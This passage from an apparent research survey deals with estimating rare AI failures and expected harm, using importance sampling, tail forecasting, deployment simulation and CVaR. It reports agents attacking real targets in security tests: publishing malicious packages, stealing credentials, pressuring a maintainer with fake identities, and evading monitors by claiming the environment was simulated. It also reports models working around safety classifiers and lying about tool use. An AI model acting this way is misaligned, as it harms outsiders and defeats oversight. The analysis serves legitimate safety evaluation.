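| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models also changed with the number of samples. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request it had given them to more. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, likewise found that tests with the randomness switched off underestimate rare harmful outputs.

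The last column counts a request once whether one of its 10,000 answers was harmful or half of them were, so it is not a failure rate. If each answer has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the request has a 63% chance of being counted.

The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model always refused. Its error rate on Olmo's answers seems to have been lower. Only 17.9% of Olmo's requests had any flagged answer, so if mistakes were spread evenly, the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 answers. It could still make more mistakes with models that phrase refusals differently.

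### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is too expensive for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, a long-established form of rare-event estimation. A more failure-prone variant of the model supplies the answers, and the tester then gives each harmful answer a weight that corrects for how much likelier the variant was to write it. With k answers x₁ to x_k, the estimate is

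P(harmful answer) ≈ (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model produces answer x, q(x) is the probability that the variant produces it, and h(x) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 if not. A tester with access to both models can calculate p(x) and q(x) by multiplying the probabilities that each model assigns to the successive words of x.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the variant once in five, and that the ratio p/q is the same for every harmful answer. That ratio is 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. Of 500 answers from the variant, about 100 will be harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's true rate. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Sampling the original model directly would take 1.25 million answers to be as precise.

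Real savings are much smaller because the ratio varies from answer to answer. Suppose half of the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the variant writes only once in 10,000 tries. Their weight is 0.00005/0.0001, or 0.5, while the weight of the other half is 0.00025. About 95% of runs with 500 answers will contain none of the heavily weighted answers and give an estimate near 0.00005, half the true value. Nearly all the other runs will contain exactly one, which raises the estimate to about 0.00105, ten times the true value. Assistant B's average harm was unreliable in the same way and for the same reason.

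In the experiments, importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues also used it to estimate how often two models, when asked leading but harmless questions, made up facts or told users what they wanted to hear. The method had a larger advantage for the second failure, which was rarer.

The number of direct samples limits how well anyone can check these estimates. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. A single harmful answer gives an interval whose upper end is more than 200 times its lower end. Angell and colleagues also excluded from the comparison every request for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. Their evidence is therefore good for probabilities around one in 1,000, weaker around one in 10,000, and absent for much rarer failures. The method needs access to the model's weights, so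 outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

An accurate estimate of the probability of a harmful answer to one wording of a request can be badly wrong for another wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer with a probability of about one in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the worst rewording. The first figure is far too small to check by direct sampling, and picking the highest of 25 estimates favours ones that are too high. But the general pattern held when they sampled 100 answers to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

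### Forecasting from the most failure-prone queries

Once testers have a failure probability for each test query, they can estimate how high the highest failure probability among many new queries is likely to be. If a share s of test queries have a failure probability above some level, the chance that at least one of n new queries does too is 1 − (1 − s)^n. Angell and colleagues found that this worked well on held-out rewordings, though their random split left rewordings of the same request on both sides of the split. The formula doesn't help with levels that no test query exceeded, because s is then zero.

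Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate past that point. They convert each query's failure probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and, for each, note the share S of test queries that score at least as high. Through those ten points they fit a straight line

ln S = aψ + b

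The worst of n queries should sit near the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast score (the paper prints this with the wrong sign on b):

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the largest value in a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose tail has this form. But the theory also allows two other types of tail, so the main basis for choosing this one is how well it fits.

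In practice, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the highest failure probability by a constant factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth-highest failure probability is 10^(−8) and the highest is 10^(−6). The exponent has shrunk from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75. The forecast for the highest failure probability is then 10^(−4.5), or one in 32,000, for 10,000 queries, about one in 2,400 for 100,000, and 8.5% for a billion. The forecast always approaches 100% as the number of queries grows.

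The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, or a key word in it, because they could calculate this from the model's word probabilities without repeated sampling. They compared their forecasts with those from a lognormal-type curve fitted to all the test queries. The table gives the typical factor by which each forecast was wrong, calculated from the average error on a logarithmic scale.

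| What the forecast was for | Fit to the ten highest scores | Fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst query | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a threshold that too few test queries had reached | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, with one output per query | 19 | 333 |

A curve fitted to all the queries mostly reflects the typical ones, which contain little information about the worst. It underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for a curve fitted to the ten highest. Testing more queries also made the ten-point forecast of the worst query more accurate, reducing its typical error from a factor of about 105 with 100 queries to about 22 with 1,000.

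Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their worst-query forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth, and 86% did when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average difference between forecast and true probability was below 0.02. Still, a developer who needs to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk couldn't rely on a single forecast.

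In a smaller experiment that came closer to measuring actual harm, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. These failures were probably easier to forecast because they had to be much more common to appear in a sample of that size.

All the forecasts assume that queries in deployment will be of the same kind as those in the test. They also extend over at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of queries takes only "slightly more extrapolation", but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice as far as they tested.

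### RareTrap and products of larger probabilities

A tester can avoid a long extrapolation by approaching the rare failure in steps and measuring each one. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* with a method called RareTrap. They apply it to responses that run to 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or repeat almost endlessly, both of which waste computing power. RareTrap requires only sending prompts and reading the responses, so it also works on commercial models.

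If F is the rare failure, and F₁, F₂ and so on are milder versions, each containing the next, then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F given the last milder version)

The run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, shows how this works. RareTrap sent 1,000 prompts, and the longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. It then made small random changes to the prompts behind that tenth, accepting a change only if the response still had at least 878 tokens, until it had 1,000 prompts again. The longest tenth of the new responses had at least 1,719 tokens, and another round raised the level to 8,118. In the final set, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore

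0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about one in 3,000. The whole run took 3,700 prompts. Direct sampling with that many would produce only one or two such responses on average, too few for a useful estimate. If the prompts in each round were independent, RareTrap's standard error would be about 17% of the estimate. The real error is larger, because new prompts are variations on old ones.

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap's estimates with direct sampling in four settings, running RareTrap five times in each. In all four settings, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about RareTrap's accuracy for failures much rarer than those they checked.

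RareTrap's prompts are artificial. It turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens from a second model's vocabulary, and few users would write anything like them. When Eshra and colleagues sent such prompts to Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73%. The results also depend heavily on the choice of second model. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 reached 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on only 0.93% of those built from the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model.

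For this reason, Eshra and colleagues say that their figures do not estimate how common the failures are in deployment. Each probability applies to a specific model on a specific set of prompts. Readers can still use the figures to compare models on the same prompts. With the Qwen3-0.6B vocabulary, the probabilities for the ten open-weight models ranged from 0.13% to 100%.

The Nemotron results also show that extrapolation can be badly wrong. On the Qwen3-0.6B prompts, 10% of responses had at least 637 tokens and 1% had at least 1,267. A power law through those two points has a tail index of about 3.3 and predicts that roughly one response in a million will reach 20,000 tokens. RareTrap's estimate is 0.93%, almost 10,000 times as high. Nearly every response that passed 1,267 tokens went on to 20,000, presumably because the model was stuck in a loop. These runaway responses are a different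 kind of failure from an ordinary long answer, so the lengths of ordinary answers can't be used to predict them.

### Earlier and later work on tiny models

This line of research on language models began with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated how often tiny models, given random inputs of a certain kind, would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities and kept tokens with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling, applied to the inputs, gave the estimates closest to the true probabilities.

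That approach requires finding inputs that cause the failure, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. We can estimate how often a chosen code appears by treating the output as random, even though nobody can find an input that produces it.

The Alignment Research Center therefore wants to estimate probabilities from a model's internal workings. In one of its examples, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active on 1% of inputs, the probability of catastrophe is 10^(−40) if the features are independent, but 1% if they are always active together. No realistic amount of sampling could confirm a figure like 10^(−40).

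In 2024 the centre acknowledged that its methods had not beaten importance sampling. Its later paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), presents a method that beats ordinary sampling, but only for wide, simple, untrained networks with random weights.

Other researchers have questioned how to score such methods. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

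p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite penalties, each method's estimates were adjusted using the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer would not have those probabilities. They use a penalty that stays finite at zero, and find that the best method depends on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. When the two were about equally bad, their stepwise method beat the strongest earlier method on two of three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could win because it tended to overestimate.

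A high estimate may be the right choice for an alarm, but like the cautious upper bounds discussed earlier, it is less suitable for calculating expected harm.

Estimates can also vary widely from run to run. In one comparison from *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), direct sampling gave a rare output a probability of about 9 in 100,000. Estimates from an existing method averaged 15 in 100,000, with a spread of 52 in 100,000, and 7.5% of them were zero.

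### From the probability of failure to expected harm

All these experiments estimate how often an output crosses a threshold, not how much harm follows. Angell and colleagues count an answer that barely reaches 0.75 on the judge's scale the same as the worst answer the model could give. RareTrap stops each over-long response just past 20,000 tokens, so it can't distinguish a response that would have ended soon afterwards from one that would never have ended. Expected harm is the probability of failure multiplied by the average harm per failure, and a better estimate of the probability improves only the first factor.

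Importance sampling could in principle estimate both at once. If a tester replaces h(x) in the formula with the severity of answer x, the weighted average estimates expected harm. The variant would then have to produce the most severe failures often, as well as the most common ones, or a few enormous terms would again dominate the average. The tester would also need severities on a ratio scale. The judge in these experiments grades how much an answer would help someone with bad intentions, but the harm also depends on whether that person acts on it.

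A judge's false flags can already distort a cheating rate below 1%, and they become a bigger problem as failures get rarer. Importance sampling doesn't help, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, including by mistake. A judge can also miss real failures. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could do harm that the judge doesn't recognise. The Alignment Research Center says it does not yet know how to build a detector that would catch most catastrophes and that a useful model would almost never set off.

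The choice of inputs matters at least as much. To turn the 28% for one wording into a failure rate per use, a tester has to weight it by how often people send that wording, as Yu and colleagues did for types of request. That frequency can change, because attackers who find a wording that works will send it again and share it. A failure that was one in a million among the test's inputs can therefore become common within days.

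## Failure rates and single incidents in real use

One way to get realistic inputs is to reuse conversations that people have had with an earlier model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues test this approach at OpenAI and call it deployment simulation.

### Replaying real conversations

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A language model then checks each reply for 20 kinds of failure, from inventing facts to giving unsafe help with self-harm. The share of replies that fail in a given way is the forecast rate for that failure. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on the model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

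OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 pairs of failure type and release, forecast and observed failure rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because the most common failure is over 100 times as frequent as the rarest. Any forecast that roughly separates common failures from rare ones will therefore correlate well with the true rates. For GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change from the previous model, GPT-5.2. In the preregistered test, the simulation did not beat this no-change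 forecast overall.

The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Type of failure | Rate for the previous model | Forecast | Observed after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The simulation is more useful when a rate changes a lot, as it did for lying about tools. Eleven of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate for eight of them. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change will do badly on cases chosen for having changed. A fairer comparison is with OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that caused failures in the past and can also predict a rise or fall. Both methods could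 make predictions for 13 large changes across three releases. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them and the existing test for seven.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast of 1.7 was about 21 times too low, and the previous model's rate would have been a much better guess. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, every forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been within a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that better engineering could remove much of the error, at least while people use the new model much as they used the old one.

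Replayed conversations also look like real use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of standard evaluations. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would therefore be unlikely to do so in replayed conversations.

### Failures below the detection floor

OpenAI says the method can't be expected, in these experiments, to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that rate would happen almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including it, but a billion conversations would contain about 100 such failures.

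The lowest rate that an audit can rule out is higher for kinds of failure that nobody has thought to look for. After GPT-5.4's release, an automated audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. The researchers assume that the audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. Even with that assumption, they can rule out only new kinds more frequent than about one in 35,000 replies, or over 28,000 in a billion.

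For failures above the floor, the simulation still measures only how often they occur. Calculator hacking was almost ten times as common as unsafe answers about self-harm, so it would count for almost ten times as much in a pooled error rate, despite being far less serious. Keeping the 20 rates separate avoids this problem, but each rate still counts mild and severe failures of the same kind equally.

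The main experiment also excluded the settings where a single failure could do the most damage: business accounts, access through OpenAI's programming interface, and Codex, its coding agent. The researchers did replay about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff, but because they couldn't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, they had another language model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original code and records of past tool use, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance. An imitation based on past responses may still be a poor guide to what happens when an agent does something new.

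Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, when used inside the company, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean nearly 100,000 cases in a billion completions, and it doesn't measure how much harm the worst of them could do.

### Crashes, injuries and deaths in automated driving

Automated driving has clearer severity bands than chatbots. A crash can damage property, injure someone or kill someone, and there are records of how often each happens to human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, used American rates to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The third column below is the rule of three applied to miles instead of prompts.

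| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one needed to show a rate no higher (95% confidence) | Miles needed to estimate such a rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |

In 2016 these distances seemed impractical. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Fleets have since grown, and evidence has become available for the mildest outcomes first, as expected from the table.

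Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared its cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. In collisions between vehicles at junctions, Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with any reported injury (95% interval 87% to 99%). It had 91% fewer of the rarer junction crashes that set off an airbag, with a wider interval of 76% to 98%. Across all types of crash, Waymo also had significantly fewer with a suspected serious injury, but the study did not test deaths separately.

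At RAND's human rates, 56.7 million miles would produce about 44 injuries but only 0.6 deaths, which is too few to show that Waymo's fleet is less deadly than human drivers. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a 54% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone. Waymo has driven much further since, which narrows all of the confidence intervals, but the estimate for deaths will always be the least certain.

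A low injury rate implies a low death rate if driverless cars have the same mix of mild and severe crashes as human drivers. If they avoid ordinary collisions but occasionally make an error that no human would, the injury rate could fall by 90% while the death rate fell much less. The lower injury rate is still strong evidence of a large benefit, because injuries are a harm in themselves.

### Agents that attacked real targets

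There is no data on severe failures by AI agents comparable to 56.7 million recorded miles. The main evidence from 2026 is a handful of incidents, most of them in cybersecurity tests.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

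In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own a few days earlier, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these tests, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models got into the real systems of three organisations. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic considers the incident involving Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

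These are almost certainly the incidents behind Anthropic's decision to raise its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The September system card refers to "recent incident disclosures" about cybersecurity evaluations without naming them, and traces the change to the Risk Report published in mid-August. By then Anthropic had disclosed its three incidents and AISI had disclosed the July test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published the day before the system card, discusses both sets of incidents together. OpenAI had also reported in July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, which may have added to the concern. A fourth Anthropic incident, from January, can't be one of the disclosures, because the company first reported it on 9 September.

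Anthropic raised the rating, citing greater uncertainty, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It had not yet finished analysing the incidents. Raising the rating is sensible if severity may be heavy-tailed, because being less sure about the tail raises expected harm even when the most likely value stays the same, as in the earlier example with two possible tail indexes.

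### What one incident can show

A single failure can refute a claim that such failures practically never happen. Suppose someone is 99% sure that an agent attacks outsiders in only one run in a billion, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the rate is one in 1,000. After one attack in 122 runs, they should be more than 99.9% sure of the higher rate. If all 122 runs were clean, their view should change far less, because that result is likely at either rate.

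The same incident is much weaker evidence about which of two similar rates is correct. It would less than double the odds of a rate of one in 1,000 relative to one in 2,000. Taken alone, one attack in 122 runs gives a 95% interval of about 0.02% to 4.5% for the attack rate.

An incident also shows testers where to look. Anthropic simulated the circumstances in which Mythos 5 had published the malicious package, and in the simulation the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to about 30% of the time. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, because they had never combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. A failure can be very rare across all uses but very common in one situation, and testers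 who don't know about that situation will probably miss the failure.

Replaying a single incident can give an estimate of a failure rate. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it recognised that they were real. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same record, it continued the attack on most attempts, so the model may have stopped the first time only by luck. The technique is much the same as deployment simulation, applied to one dangerous conversation instead of a million ordinary ones.

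The severity of what happened can also mislead. The attempt on the open-source project caused almost no measured harm because a careful maintainer rejected the code. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If such an attempt succeeded one time in 20 and then did 10,000 units of harm, its expected harm would be 500 units, although most attempts would cause no measurable harm. Nobody has reliable values for the success rate or the harm, but a tester who records only the outcome of a failed attempt in effect treats its chance of success as zero.

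### How an incident can mislead

An incident count doesn't establish a general failure rate. Nine of 43 runs is 21%, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. These runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort. AISI also set up some tasks incorrectly, which gave the agent reason to think it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. The institute says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

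The choice of denominator matters even more. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents comprising six runs, or about one run per 23,500 records. After finding a fourth incident, the company searched roughly 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as severe. That brought the total to seven runs, or about one per 69 million records. The two rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000, and both are far below the 80% in the simulated version. Each of the three rates could be right for its own circumstances. Estimating expected harm in ordinary use from any of them would require knowing how often ordinary use resembles the test. Anthropic considers such a resemblance unlikely because users don't normally tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

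A run of disclosures can also look like a sudden rise in incidents. OpenAI's report in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it eventually found an incident from January. More reports in one summer may therefore partly reflect more searching. The incidents also had different causes. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that OpenAI's agents escaped containment, Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet by accident, and AISI allowed access on purpose. Martin thinks the incidents shared a lack of monitoring. A failure rate that treated them as repeated draws from one distribution would not describe any of the actual situations.

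Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated, but that is not a good reason to dismiss the incidents. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation and described its three incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after editing the records to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 then became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

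In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in replications of the AISI test. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

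This reasoning can also distort failure rates. When Anthropic ran a new monitor on the record of Mythos 5's attack, the monitor accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated and did not flag the attack. The graders in OpenAI's deployment simulation also read the model's reasoning when they look for misaligned behaviour. If a grader accepts a similar claim, it can count a severe failure in the sample as a success.

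## Measures that take severity into account

Even if testers catch every failure and score its harm correctly, which system looks safest can depend on how they summarise the scores. Suppose three assistants, C, D and E, each handle 100 tasks. C fails three times, causing 1 unit of harm in two of the failures and 100 units in the other. D fails 10 times, causing 8 units each time, and E fails 40 times, causing 5 units each time.

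| Measure | C | D | E | Looks safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3% | 10% | 40% | C |
| Mean harm per task | 1.02 | 0.80 | 2.00 | D |
| Rate of failures below 50 units | 2% | 10% | 40% | C |
| Rate of failures of 50 units or more | 1% | 0% | 0% | D and E |
| CVaR (average of the worst 5% of tasks) | 20.4 | 8 | 5 | E |
| Trimmed mean (without the five highest and five lowest values) | 0 | 0.44 | 1.94 | C |

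Only the mean estimates expected harm, and C's mean depends on one failure. The 95% interval for the rate of such failures runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so C's true mean could be as low as 0.05 or as high as 5.5. C could therefore be much safer than D or much worse than E.

### Weights and bands

Testers who have only severity grades need to assign them weights to calculate a mean. If a failure below 50 units counts as 1 and a more severe one as w, C scores 2 + w, D scores 10 and E scores 40. C looks safest when w is below 8 and least safe when it is above 38. Few benchmark developers could justify choosing a weight in either range, and Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. Testers can avoid this problem by using losses in money or hours where someone has recorded them.

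Reporting a separate failure rate for each severity band requires no weights. Each rate comes from a pass/fail count, so it is easy to estimate, and the rule of three applies when the count is zero. But the top band has no upper limit, so C's worst failure would count the same at 50 units as at 50 million. Judging whether C is better than D also still requires deciding how many mild failures are as bad as one severe failure, which means choosing w.

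*HarmProfile* describes a model's risk in more detail, by the content, severity and variation of its harmful outputs, using more than 80,000 outputs from 23 models. A collection of failures doesn't show how often they occur in use, so a tester would still need a failure rate to estimate expected harm.

*Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a metric that weights the severity of a jailbreak by its "execution likelihood", the probability that someone carries out the threat given the model's response. The paper models this likelihood from the cost of carrying out the threat. Despite its name, the metric is not the long-run average harm per use. For example, a scam that does 10 units of harm and has a one in five chance of being carried out would score 2, while an attack that does 1,000 units of harm and has a one in 1,000 chance would score 1. The metric's weakness is that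 nobody has observed most of these likelihoods. If the true chance of the attack were one in 100, it would score 10 and rank above the scam.

### CVaR and the worst 5%

Conditional value at risk, also called expected shortfall, is the average of the worst outcomes. For the worst 5%, a tester first finds the value that only 5% of outcomes exceed, known as the value at risk (VaR), and then averages everything above it:

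CVaR = mean of X, given that X ≥ VaR

With 10,000 scored tasks, this means averaging the worst 500.

CVaR doesn't count harm outside the chosen share. E does the most harm in total, but CVaR ranks it as safest because 35 of its 40 failures fall outside that share.

CVaR also gives no information beyond the mean when fewer than 5% of tasks fail. The worst 5% then includes every failure and some harmless tasks, so CVaR is 20 times the mean. This is true of C, and of Assistants A and B from the earlier example. A tester who wants to look at severe failures separately has to choose a smaller share of tasks, or take the worst 5% of failures rather than of all tasks.

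### SHARP

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used CVaR to rank 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were also being ranked, judged each answer for bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and unreliable claims. Each kind of harm received a combined score h between 0 and 1. *SHARP* converted each score to −ln(1 − h), with a tiny constant added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and summed the four results. A model's CVaR is the average of this sum over its worst 5% of prompts (about 45).

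The table shows six of the models. The last column follows from the two averages.

| Model | Average over all prompts | Average over the worst 5% (95% interval) | Share of the total from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 (1.31 to 2.00) | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 (3.30 to 4.25) | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 (3.15 to 3.83) | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 (4.95 to 5.61) | 22% |
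| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 (5.11 to 6.49) | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 (6.89 to 10.17) | 19% |

The scores published by Abhishek and colleagues don't show what they claim, that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have almost the same average, and their CVaRs differ by only 8%. These two models are also the only ones that swap ranks when CVaR replaces the average, and their intervals overlap.

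The paper's example of a "decision flip" is gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, but the two models rank seventh and eighth on both measures. The 95% interval for the difference between their CVaRs includes zero. Across all 11 models, the highest average is nearly 14 times the lowest, while the highest CVaR is only five times the lowest.

In the last column, about 45 prompts account for over half of the harm score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model, but only a fifth of the score of the least safe one. If this pattern holds more widely, the average becomes less reliable as models get safer, because it depends on fewer prompts.

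These results can't show whether the harm is heavy-tailed. A score capped at 1 can't record extreme values, and for all but one of the models, the CVaR of the combined 0-to-1 score lies between 0.96 and 1.00. The logarithm spreads these scores out, but the formula determines by how much. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles the converted score whether the harm rises by 1% or a thousandfold. The converted score for each kind of harm also has a ceiling of about 13.8, set by the constant of one in a million. With a constant of one in a billion, the ceiling would be 20.7 for the same answers.

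Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are ordinal and do not estimate real-world harm. They also note that a model can score well by refusing to answer. SHARP is a reasonable way to find the prompts on which a model does worst, but its CVaR does not measure expected loss.

### Why CVaR is hard to estimate

Even when harm is measured on a ratio scale, CVaR has the same problem as the mean. If severity follows a Pareto distribution, the severities above any cutoff also follow one, with the same tail index. The CVaR of 10,000 failures here is the average of the 500 most severe, so its relative precision is about that of an ordinary average of 500 failures.

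*Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) gives an error bound for a CVaR estimate that discards extremely large values. When the variance is infinite, the bound shrinks as the sample grows at the same slow rate as the error of the mean. For the worst 5%, the bound is also 20 times as wide as for the whole distribution. The relative error grows by less, about 2.7 times when α is 1.5, because CVaR is larger than the mean.

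According to *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010), when losses are heavy-tailed, the error in estimating a high cutoff is typically much smaller than the error in estimating the average loss beyond it. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) finds that if the only assumption is a Pareto tail with a finite mean, N observations can't in general give a reliable CVaR for a share smaller than some constant divided by N.

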